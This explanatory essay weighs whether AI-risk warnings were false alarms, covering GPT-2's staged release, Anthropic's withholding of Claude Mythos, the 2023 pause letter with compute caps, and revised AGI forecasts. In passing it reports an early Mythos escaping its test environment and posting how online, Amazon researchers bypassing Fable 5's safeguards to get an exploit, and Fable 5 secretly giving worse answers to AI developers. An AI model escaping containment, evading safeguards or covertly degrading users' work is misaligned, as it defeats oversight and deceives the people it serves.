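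Latané and Darley studied how people respond to smoke when others ignore it, not how they respond to the tenth false alarm. Ordinary fire alarms suggest that people can tolerate many false alarms when responding is easy. Suppose leaving a building takes ten minutes, and staying in a real fire would take forty years off your life. Leaving is worth it even if only one alarm in two million is real. Yet one of Yudkowsky's commenters admitted to normally ignoring fire alarms. Stopping AI development would be a far greater sacrifice than losing ten minutes, so people can reasonably ask for a more reliable alarm before they agree to it.

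It is also reasonable to lose some trust in a forecaster when a dated forecast doesn't come true. In November 2026, Shlegeris wrote that there was maybe a 20 percent chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to go about life normally. Suppose you thought he was as likely to be right as a skeptic who put the chance at zero. After one year without such an event, the chance that Shlegeris was right falls from 50 percent to 44. If he made the same forecast every year and five such years passed, it would fall to about 25. This assumes the risk is the same each year. If it rises as AI improves, the early years without an event are weaker evidence about later ones, but Shlegeris would have to say that he expects the risk to rise before those early years pass.

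## Models withheld as too dangerous: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

Two AI companies have gone further than the warnings Jones complained about by withholding a new language model from the public as too dangerous. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos in April 2026. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model nine months later, and Anthropic began selling a restricted version of Mythos after two months. No disaster followed either release, so critics count both as false alarms, and Marcus thinks they were advertising.

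### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a text predictor with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. Given a familiar subject such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which said "we are not releasing the trained model". OpenAI worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading news, abuse, spam and phishing messages, so it published a much smaller version instead.

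Others soon shortened this to "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could build their own GPT-2, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first, leave time to discuss the consequences, and give the field a case study in when to publish. It promised to revisit the subject in six months but named no condition for releasing the full model.

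In May, OpenAI adopted what it called *staged release*, which means publishing progressively larger versions of a model while watching for misuse.

| 2019 | Largest public version | OpenAI's position on the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Withheld as an experiment |
| May | 355 million | Shared with selected partners only |
| August | 774 million | To be released in a few months, unless misuse or a partner's findings change the plan |
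| November | 1.5 billion | Released |

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell had found that 72 percent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. The lack of reported misuse was better evidence about the smaller versions, because nobody outside OpenAI and its partners had yet been able to misuse the full one. To compare the versions, OpenAI relied on another Cornell result, in which readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10 and text from the 774-million-parameter version, released in August,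 6.72. If the August version was almost as convincing and few people had abused it, releasing the full model probably added little risk.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on. If 1 percent of the posts on a website were machine-written, and a detector caught 95 percent of those but wrongly flagged 5 percent of human posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate.

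### What people said in 2019

Many academics scorned OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, the machine learning researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from checking its work. Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI", saying that the work was good, withholding it made it look better, and OpenAI got to talk about saving the world.

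In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model. He was certain that people would use such models maliciously. But he estimated that anyone with about $100,000 could build an equivalent, so withholding GPT-2 would keep it from small organizations without stopping a foreign government, which he considered the most likely abuser. Withholding it would still give people at least a couple of months to prepare. People who find a security flaw in software are expected to warn the defenders before publishing the details, and he wasn't sure he wanted AI researchers to behave differently.

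Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He feared that people would use GPT-2 to fake grassroots support for political causes, though he thought it "probably won't break the internet". His main argument was that researchers should practice making release decisions on a model with modest risks before they have to make them about a dangerous one.

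By August, some critics had partly accepted that argument. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Nvidia engineer Chip Huyen said the staged release had done little good because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted a staged release for its own model, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2, objected that withholding it mostly slowed the people working on countermeasures, since models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting fake text. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need many past examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

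Machine-written junk did arrive, but years later and from better models. By early 2026, maintainers of free software were receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, which Linux developers called "AI slop". The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was spending hours a day on AI-generated reports. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns that were using its models, and said the models didn't seem to have noticeably increased the campaigns' audiences. Howard was right that people would misuse language models, but they used systems that companies had openly put on the market, and nine more months without GPT-2 would not have changed that.

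### Why Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to several large technology companies, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

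Mythos differed most from Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, in writing *exploits*, which are working attacks that take advantage of a flaw. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that in Anthropic's tests on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos produced 181.

Unlike OpenAI in February 2019, Anthropic said what it needed before it could give its users models this capable: safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs". It wanted to release such models eventually, and planned to try out the safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos added that the company's formal safety policy had not required it to withhold the model, and that the company still considered the risk of catastrophe low.

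### How good the evidence was

The British government's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, a 32-step task that the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize Mythos for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

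The count of flaws was harder to judge, since a program could find every flaw by flagging every line of code. In April, Anthropic had only a small sample to show how accurate Mythos was. Human reviewers had checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent. In an update on May 22, Anthropic said that reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the reported flaws in free software that Mythos had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were both real and as serious as Mythos had claimed. These are good results for an automated search, but they don't show how much better Mythos was than earlier models, since Anthropic gave no comparable figures for an older model searching the same code.

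The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. He was suspicious of the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. Anthropic said that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. Withholding such details is standard practice in the industry, but it leaves outsiders unable to check the claims. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that without the data, Schneier couldn't know that the claim about Mythos was false, either.

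Three days later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and found some support for each side. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the existing trend at writing exploits, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, but its advantage at finding flaws was unclear. In May, 21 large organizations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but they had also received a lot of free computing to look for them. In curl, which other AI tools had already searched, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Some skeptics had argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI said the two models seemed equal partly because some tests had used an early, weaker version of Mythos. It concluded that Mythos's abilities weren't just hype and that wide access to them would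 probably force everyone to patch software much faster.

Some defenders got more done in the two months than others. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By May 22, volunteers who maintain free software had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

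### What the public got

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it built on the same underlying model as a new version of Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic still held that position 18 days before the release, when it wrote in its May 22 update that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards. About a week after the update, it said it was making "swift progress", as 9to5Mac (2026) reported.

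Fable 5 differs somewhat from what Anthropic had withheld. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described it as a product that won't carry out cybersecurity tasks. Separate programs screen for requests about hacking or biology and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic gave only vetted partners Claude Mythos 5, the version without those limits on hacking. In October it let more security professionals apply for access, but it still hadn't opened the full hacking abilities to everyone.

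On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, supply an exploit. Anthropic replied that this had revealed no ability unique to Mythos, but it strengthened the safeguards. It said that the new ones stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time and that government testers had called them "extraordinarily strong". They also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day.

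### "Scare, hype, release"

When Fable 5 came out, Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had played the media "like a fiddle", following a routine he called "scare, hype, release". In his account, newspapers panicked, the company held hushed meetings in Washington, and its valuation jumped. Anthropic then "tacked some guardrails on" and started selling the model it had called too dangerous.

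Marcus's strongest evidence is that three of the seven people who signed the GPT-2 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped found Anthropic. Marcus wrote that they had been "running literally the same play for seven years". Clark did much of the explaining of GPT-2 to the public, including testifying to Congress, and in 2026 he was running Anthropic's institute for studying AI's effects on society.

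The timing also helps his case, since Fortune (2026) reported that the public release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026) described panic among executives and officials after the April warning, which drew more attention from potential customers than most advertisements do. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in free use also looks less generous because the companies receiving it might later pay for the product. Even Simon Willison, who thought the caution was probably warranted, said that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz".

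The shared names are weaker evidence than they look, because you would expect these people to withhold a model again whether they had learned in 2019 that fear attracts publicity or sincerely believed that developers should hold back risky models. Their record between GPT-2 and Mythos fits Marcus's account badly. "The same play for seven years" suggests a habit, but Anthropic says that Mythos was the first model for which it published a system card without making the model generally available. If the company had found withholding to be good advertising, it would presumably have done it more often.

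Fable 5 provided better evidence of mixed motives. According to the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*, the model at first gave deliberately worse answers to people building advanced AI, without their knowledge. Anthropic could call this a precaution, but it also handicapped competitors. After developers protested, Anthropic changed the rule so that users would always know when the model was declining such a request or passing it to a weaker model. The article still called it reasonable to sell a restricted version to the public and give the full one to vetted partners while security teams caught up.

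### Were the conditions for release met?

Readers can check Marcus's charge without knowing anyone's motives. If a company says in advance what conditions would make a release acceptable, and waits until those conditions hold, the release doesn't contradict the warning.

In August 2019, OpenAI said for the first time that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plan to release the full GPT-2 model. Neither did, and it released the model in November. This didn't contradict a firm claim, because OpenAI had said in February that it wasn't sure withholding the model was right. But its reasons did change. In February it was mainly worried about harm. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

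For Mythos, Anthropic stated its condition on the first day and never replaced it. Marcus's summary, that Mythos was suddenly "no longer too dangerous to release", leaves the condition out. Whether Anthropic met it is less certain. The company never said how strong the safeguards had to be, and it decided for itself that they were strong enough, 18 days after saying they weren't. Before the launch, outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around them, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short trial. Amazon's report came later. Anthropic had arguably met its condition in part on June 9, and it had a stronger case for having met it on July 1, after government testers had examined the new safeguards, though the public learned of their praise through Anthropic. By the five questions, Anthropic did not move the goalposts. It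 set a real condition but left the threshold vague, and it had the most to gain from deciding that the condition was met.

### Three reasons to hold a model back

Whether an uneventful release embarrasses a company depends on why it withheld the model.

If a model is dangerous in itself, releasing it without restrictions should do serious harm. GPT-2's full release did not, which is strong evidence against anyone who thought it was a menace, though OpenAI's own statements were more tentative than that. Mythos has not been tested in this way, because the version that anyone can buy refuses the tasks that caused the alarm. Marcus is right that the world has not ended, but his evidence comes from this safer version.

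Anthropic's main claim was that the danger would last only until defenses were ready. If so, a quiet release could mean either that the delay worked or that it was never necessary, so the state of the defenses at release is more informative. Most of the reported flaws in free software were still unfixed in late May, which left the public relying mainly on Fable 5's safeguards and made Amazon's discovery more serious than it would have been a year later. Anthropic had also warned that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that GPT-5.5 also beat the AI Security Institute's forecast of how fast hacking skills would grow, so defenders were always going to have a short head start.

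A third reason to withhold a model is to set a precedent, which can apply even if the model isn't dangerous. Clark and Zelikman both gave this reason in 2019. It should be judged by whether later developers behaved better, and they did not copy the staged release much. According to The Decoder, companies instead settled on testing their models, adding safeguards and then selling them. Anthropic returned to that approach with Fable 5. OpenAI also doesn't seem to have considered that a precedent could give critics a reason to dismiss later warnings, as GPT-2 did when Anthropic presented much stronger evidence seven years later.

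### What a company's motives say about other people's warnings

Anthropic profits when people believe its models are powerful, which is a good reason to discount its unsupported claims and give the British tests more weight than its own. That reason doesn't apply to Yudkowsky or Soares, who don't work there and want governments to stop the whole industry, including Anthropic. An advocate who takes money from an AI company, or owns part of one, deserves some of the same suspicion, but critics have to show the connection for each person.

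Both warnings were about people misusing an obedient tool. OpenAI feared fake news and spam, and Anthropic feared that criminals and hostile governments would use Mythos to break into computers. Yudkowsky and Bostrom make a different argument, that a far more capable AI would pursue goals of its own. GPT-2's harmlessness and Fable 5's strong safeguards are therefore very weak evidence for or against their argument. The most relevant part of the Mythos story received less attention. During internal use, an early version got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites.

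Advocates can still damage their own credibility by repeating a company's marketing. Anyone who cited Anthropic's April count of thousands of flaws as proof of danger relied on a figure from a company with a commercial interest in making it sound large, and reviewers had checked only a small sample. That person could instead have cited the AI Security Institute, which reported more modest results and listed the ways the test was too easy.

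## The 2023 pause letter and the line drawn at GPT-4

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No pause followed, and companies have since released many stronger systems without a catastrophe. Critics conclude that the signers drew their line in the wrong place. That would follow if the signers had predicted disaster for anything beyond GPT-4, so the letter's wording matters.

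### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers, and asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

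The signers wrote very little about GPT-4 itself. They said that current systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and that such systems can pose profound risks, and they urged developers to make existing systems safer and more accurate. They didn't call GPT-4 a menace or ask OpenAI to withdraw it. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute confirmed that it was not asking for a ban on systems already on the market.

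The signers raise most of the harms in four questions, asking whether to let machines flood the news with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart and replace us, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. They obviously thought these dangers were real, but nobody can check a question against events. They make only one outright forecast, at the end of a list of things for governments to fund, where they mention the "dramatic economic and political disruptions (especially to democracy) that AI will cause".

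| Passage | Kind of statement | Can anyone score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories should pause for six months | Request | No |
| Current systems are becoming human-competitive at general tasks | Claim about 2023 | Yes, and it looks right |
| Nobody can understand, predict or reliably control the newest systems | Claim about 2023 | Partly |
| The four questions about harms | Questions | No |
| AI will cause dramatic disruption | Forecast | Not without a date or a size |
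| Developers should wait until they are confident that a powerful system's effects will be positive | Rule | No |

The claim about control has held up fairly well, since OpenAI could not contain its own agents in July 2026. But the signers never wrote that a model stronger than GPT-4 would cause a disaster within some period, or that they would relax if it didn't. The first of the five questions is whether anyone stated a criterion beforehand, and the letter contains none that could be scored. The institute acknowledged in its FAQ that it might be wrong to expect human-level AI soon.

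Many early signers didn't expect a catastrophe either. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, nearly all early signers. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21 of them. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter suggest. They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

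Thirty-seven volunteers aren't a representative sample of the 31,810 people whose signatures the institute now counts. Their answers are still useful because they date from the spring of 2023, before anyone knew how GPT-4's successors would behave. Vardi therefore didn't invent his doubts afterward. A critic can still ask why he signed a letter he mostly rejected, and readers who assumed that the signatories agreed with it made a reasonable mistake.

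One signer, James Koppel, did tell Struckman and Kupiec that he didn't think anything more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop at all, because even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be too much.

### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

Yudkowsky thought the signers were asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which *Time* published the same month, he called for a moratorium on large training runs that would be "indefinite and worldwide", with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the participating governments should be willing to destroy it with an airstrike.

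Yudkowsky also predicted, "If we go ahead on this everyone will die". He was writing about superhuman AI, so the models that companies have released since 2023 don't test his forecast. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years. His forecast has no date, but it would be wrong if somebody built a superhuman AI with roughly today's understanding and people survived, though nobody can run that test until very late.

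A commenter on the article anticipated the present argument, writing that if AI kept progressing and nothing very bad happened for a few years, people would assume the doomsayers had overreacted, and it would be harder to raise the alarm the next time.

### Limits by training computation

A law would have to define "more powerful than GPT-4." The institute suggested measuring the total computation used to train a model, and most later proposals do the same. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as 3.5 × 7.1. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) points out that this total is easily confused with FLOPS, the number of operations *per second*, which is a measure of chip speed.

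A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations. Aguirre (2023) cited an estimate of 2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*. A top gaming graphics card would need about a thousand years to do half that many operations.

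Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, gave three reasons for regulating this number. It tracks capability well, inspectors can count it, and reaching a high number requires scarce chips that only a few companies can make. He left the exact limit open but used 10^25 as an example.

Others were stricter. *Taking control* (Miotti 2023) proposed a worldwide cap of 10^24, "around the size of ChatGPT", which only a single international laboratory could exceed. Miotti also drafted a treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, which organized the one-sentence statement on extinction, suggested to a US agency that special rules should start at around 10^23, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3. The Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group, wanted to stop developers from publishing the parameters of any model above 3 × 10^24.

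| Proposal | Limit | What would happen above it | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10^23 | Rules that a downloadable model could hardly meet | Llama 2 |
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | Ban outside one international laboratory | GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Aguirre, 2023 | 10^25, as an example | Ban | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |
| Center for AI Policy, by early 2024 | 3 × 10^24 | Ban on downloadable versions | Falcon 180B |

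Llama 2, Falcon 180B and DeepSeek-V3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemini Ultra took about 5 × 10^25 operations to train, according to an estimate in *GATE* (2025). In 2024 the consultancy Gladstone AI offered another example, a limit just above GPT-4 and Gemini. When readers objected, Gladstone replied that its numbers were only illustrations, in a response reproduced in *On the Gladstone Report*.

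Opponents complained that such rules would have outlawed models people were already using, and they were right about some of the proposals. GPT-4 had been on sale for months when Miotti suggested capping training compute at about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had used.

### What the safe releases show

A limit on model size can be a precaution, so exceeding it without disaster doesn't prove it was wrong. Critics infer otherwise because advocates wanted to ban models above a certain size, companies released them, and nothing terrible happened. But a town might ban trucks over ten tons from an old bridge because nobody knows how much the bridge can bear. If a twelve-ton truck gets across, that doesn't refute the engineers, since they never said the bridge would collapse at eleven.

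Miotti and Aguirre both wrote things in 2023 that fit this reading. Miotti said the most advanced systems were "not yet powerful enough to pose extinction risks", although GPT-4 was far above his cap. Aguirre predicted that the first systems past GPT-4 would "initially be like those now, but much better", with the unknown territory beyond them. Both men expected uneventful releases at first. Gladstone's *AI Action Plan* (2024) defends a "wide margin of safety" on the grounds that the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible.

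Aguirre came closest to making a claim that later events could disprove, though he hedged it with "may". He suggested that GPT-4's amount of computation might mark the border between matching people and surpassing them. Gemini Ultra used more than twice as much and was not superhuman in general, so if there is a border there, it isn't sharp.

A few good outcomes are weak evidence of safety. Suppose each release above the limit carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, a risk most people would consider outrageous. The chance of getting through ten releases safely would still be 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent. Someone who initially thought a 2 percent risk and no risk at all were equally likely should, after ten safe releases, still think there is about a 45 percent chance that the 2 percent figure is right.

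The defense gets weaker as releases accumulate, though. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025. If each release carried a 2 percent risk of disaster, the chance of no disaster would be about 36 percent over 50 releases and about 13 percent over 100. After 100 safe releases, the person who started at 50 percent should be down to about 12 percent. The record is therefore decent evidence against a 2 percent risk for every model above Miotti's cap, but hardly any evidence against a risk of one in a thousand, which would leave a 90 percent chance of 100 safe releases.

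These figures assume that the releases are independent and equally risky. A much stronger model could carry a risk that none of the hundred had.

The bridge comparison fails in one respect, because engineers know roughly how bridges break and can calculate a safe load, while nobody had a calculation that pointed to 10^24 or 10^25. People chose numbers near GPT-4 or ChatGPT largely because those were the strongest systems around. Miotti supported his figure with estimates of the brain's computing power and with test scores such as GPT-4's result on the bar exam. This evidence shows that AI was getting close to human ability, but it doesn't justify choosing one power of ten over another. The uncertainty that makes these limits impossible to refute also means that they had no firm basis.

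A limit also gives up benefits if the models above it turn out to be harmless. Koppel's 1 percent argument would justify giving up a great deal if the risk were 1 percent, but it doesn't establish that figure. A commenter on Yudkowsky's article made the same point about airstrikes. The commenter said the plan made sense to someone who thought doom was more than 99 percent likely without it, but was "absolutely insane" if the chance was below 20 percent.

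Limits on computation become outdated whether or not models are safe, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. *An International Agreement* puts DeepSeek-V3 near the state of the art in August 2025, though training it took only 3 × 10^24 operations, about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated total. Its developer could have trained it legally under a cap at GPT-4's level. *Data-Centric AI Governance* therefore advises against relying on such limits alone. Yudkowsky had allowed for this problem by asking for a ceiling that falls over time. *An International Agreement* acknowledges that restricting capabilities would be preferable, but it has no measure of them as convenient as computation.

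### What signers and organizers did later

The 2025 drafters kept the strict limit at 10^24 operations, but others have raised theirs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for enforcing international agreements, lists a ban above 10^27 under both Miotti's and Aguirre's names, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25. Miotti's new limit is a thousand times the cap he recommended in 2023. He argued then that new methods keep making AI more dangerous at a given level of computation. That is a reason to lower a limit, so raising it this much needs a different justification, such as the good record of larger models or the difficulty of banning products that millions of people already use. Raising the cap isn't moving the goalposts, because the 2023 cap was a precaution and not a prediction, but it amounts to conceding that the old number was either too low to be practical or too cautious.

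The Future of Life Institute also changed its request. In September 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More than 134,000 people have signed, about four times as many as signed the 2023 letter. The new request doesn't restrict today's models and has no six-month limit, which brings it closer to what Yudkowsky wanted in 2023. It is consistent with the 2023 letter, in which superhuman minds were already one of the four worries, and the institute still invites people to sign that letter on its website.

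Marcus, who also signed the letter, didn't need to change his position, because he wants AI regulated but rejects the warnings of extinction. Critics who count the safe releases against everyone who signed the letter include Marcus, even though he never predicted that those releases would cause a disaster.

Elon Musk is harder to defend. Fortune (2023) reported that July, less than four months after the letter came out, that he had launched his own AI company, xAI. He said its aims were to "understand the universe" and to prevent the extinction of mankind. Founding a company would not have broken the proposed pause on the largest training runs, which never took effect. But xAI soon joined the race that the signers had described as out of control, and Musk was one of the most famous signers.

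## Forecast dates that were pushed back

Some AI risk advocates have published dates, mostly for when AI will match or surpass people, though the signers of the pause letter set no deadline for anything to go wrong. Critics complain that the dates are pushed back as they get closer. Their usual example is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. Nine months later, newspapers reported that its lead author had pushed back his forecast for the possible destruction of humanity. By November 2026, he and his colleagues again expected the crucial events in 2027.

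### What a forecast date can mean

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent in some later year. The most likely single year is 2027, though the forecaster thinks it's 80 percent likely to be some other year. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2029. A reporter who compares the most likely year from an old article with the median from a new one will find a two-year delay, even if the forecast hasn't changed.

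A scenario describes one possible path, and its timeline tends to be too short if its writers pick the most likely length for each step. Suppose a project has five steps, and each takes one month with 80 percent probability and six months otherwise. A scenario in which every step takes one month ends after five months. But all five steps take one month only 33 percent of the time, and the median project takes ten months.

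### The dates behind AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) presented *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, as their "best guess" about superhuman AI. In the story, AI systems take over coding early in 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, they kill everyone by 2030.

When *AI 2027* came out, 2027 was its authors' most likely year for AGI, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who also worked on the scenario, disclosed Kokotajlo's median at the time in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That median had moved a year later while they were writing, and they kept the old date partly because changing it would have been annoying. They didn't add a note about the longer medians to the scenario's own website until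 November 2025. Readers who saw a year in the title and "best guess" underneath could reasonably have taken 2027 as the prediction.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, gives both men's past medians for AGI.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI safety leaned toward early dates |
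| 2022 | 2027, by December | 2050, in July | Lifland had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Models of the gap between benchmarks and real work |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland: corrections to their model |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |

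Kokotajlo's forecasts from 2018 imply a median of about 2070 for AGI, so his date has become much earlier since then. But his median was about four and a half years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026, so the critics could fairly say that, by his forecasts, AGI had come no nearer in those three years.

Some of the 2025 delays came from mistakes. The group paid an outside critic a $500 bounty for finding errors in its forecasting model, and replaced the model at the end of the year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old version had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

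The press then made the delay look bigger than it was. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* compared the old 2027 date with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The headline referred to Kokotajlo, but the 2034 date came from the new model with Lifland's settings, which the group's website displayed by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. He had already said on X in November that his dates had been later than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". The AI Futures Project complained about the coverage, but admitted it had not made its old medians or its new most likely year very prominent.

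### Earlier again

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead moved their forecasts earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). They were forecasting the *automated coder*, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

They relied on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, the lower estimate alone brings the date forward about six months. The forecast therefore depended on Kokotajlo's impressions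 as well as on METR's data.

By August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The forecasters also changed what they were forecasting. Their earlier materials implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns caused by governments, though some of them had been assuming there would be none. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that from then on, all their dates would assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. They announced the change and gave a reason, so it isn't goalpost moving, but it makes the forecasts harder to score. If there is no automated coder by 2030, the forecasters and their critics will have to agree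 on whether anyone slowed AI down before they can judge the forecasts.

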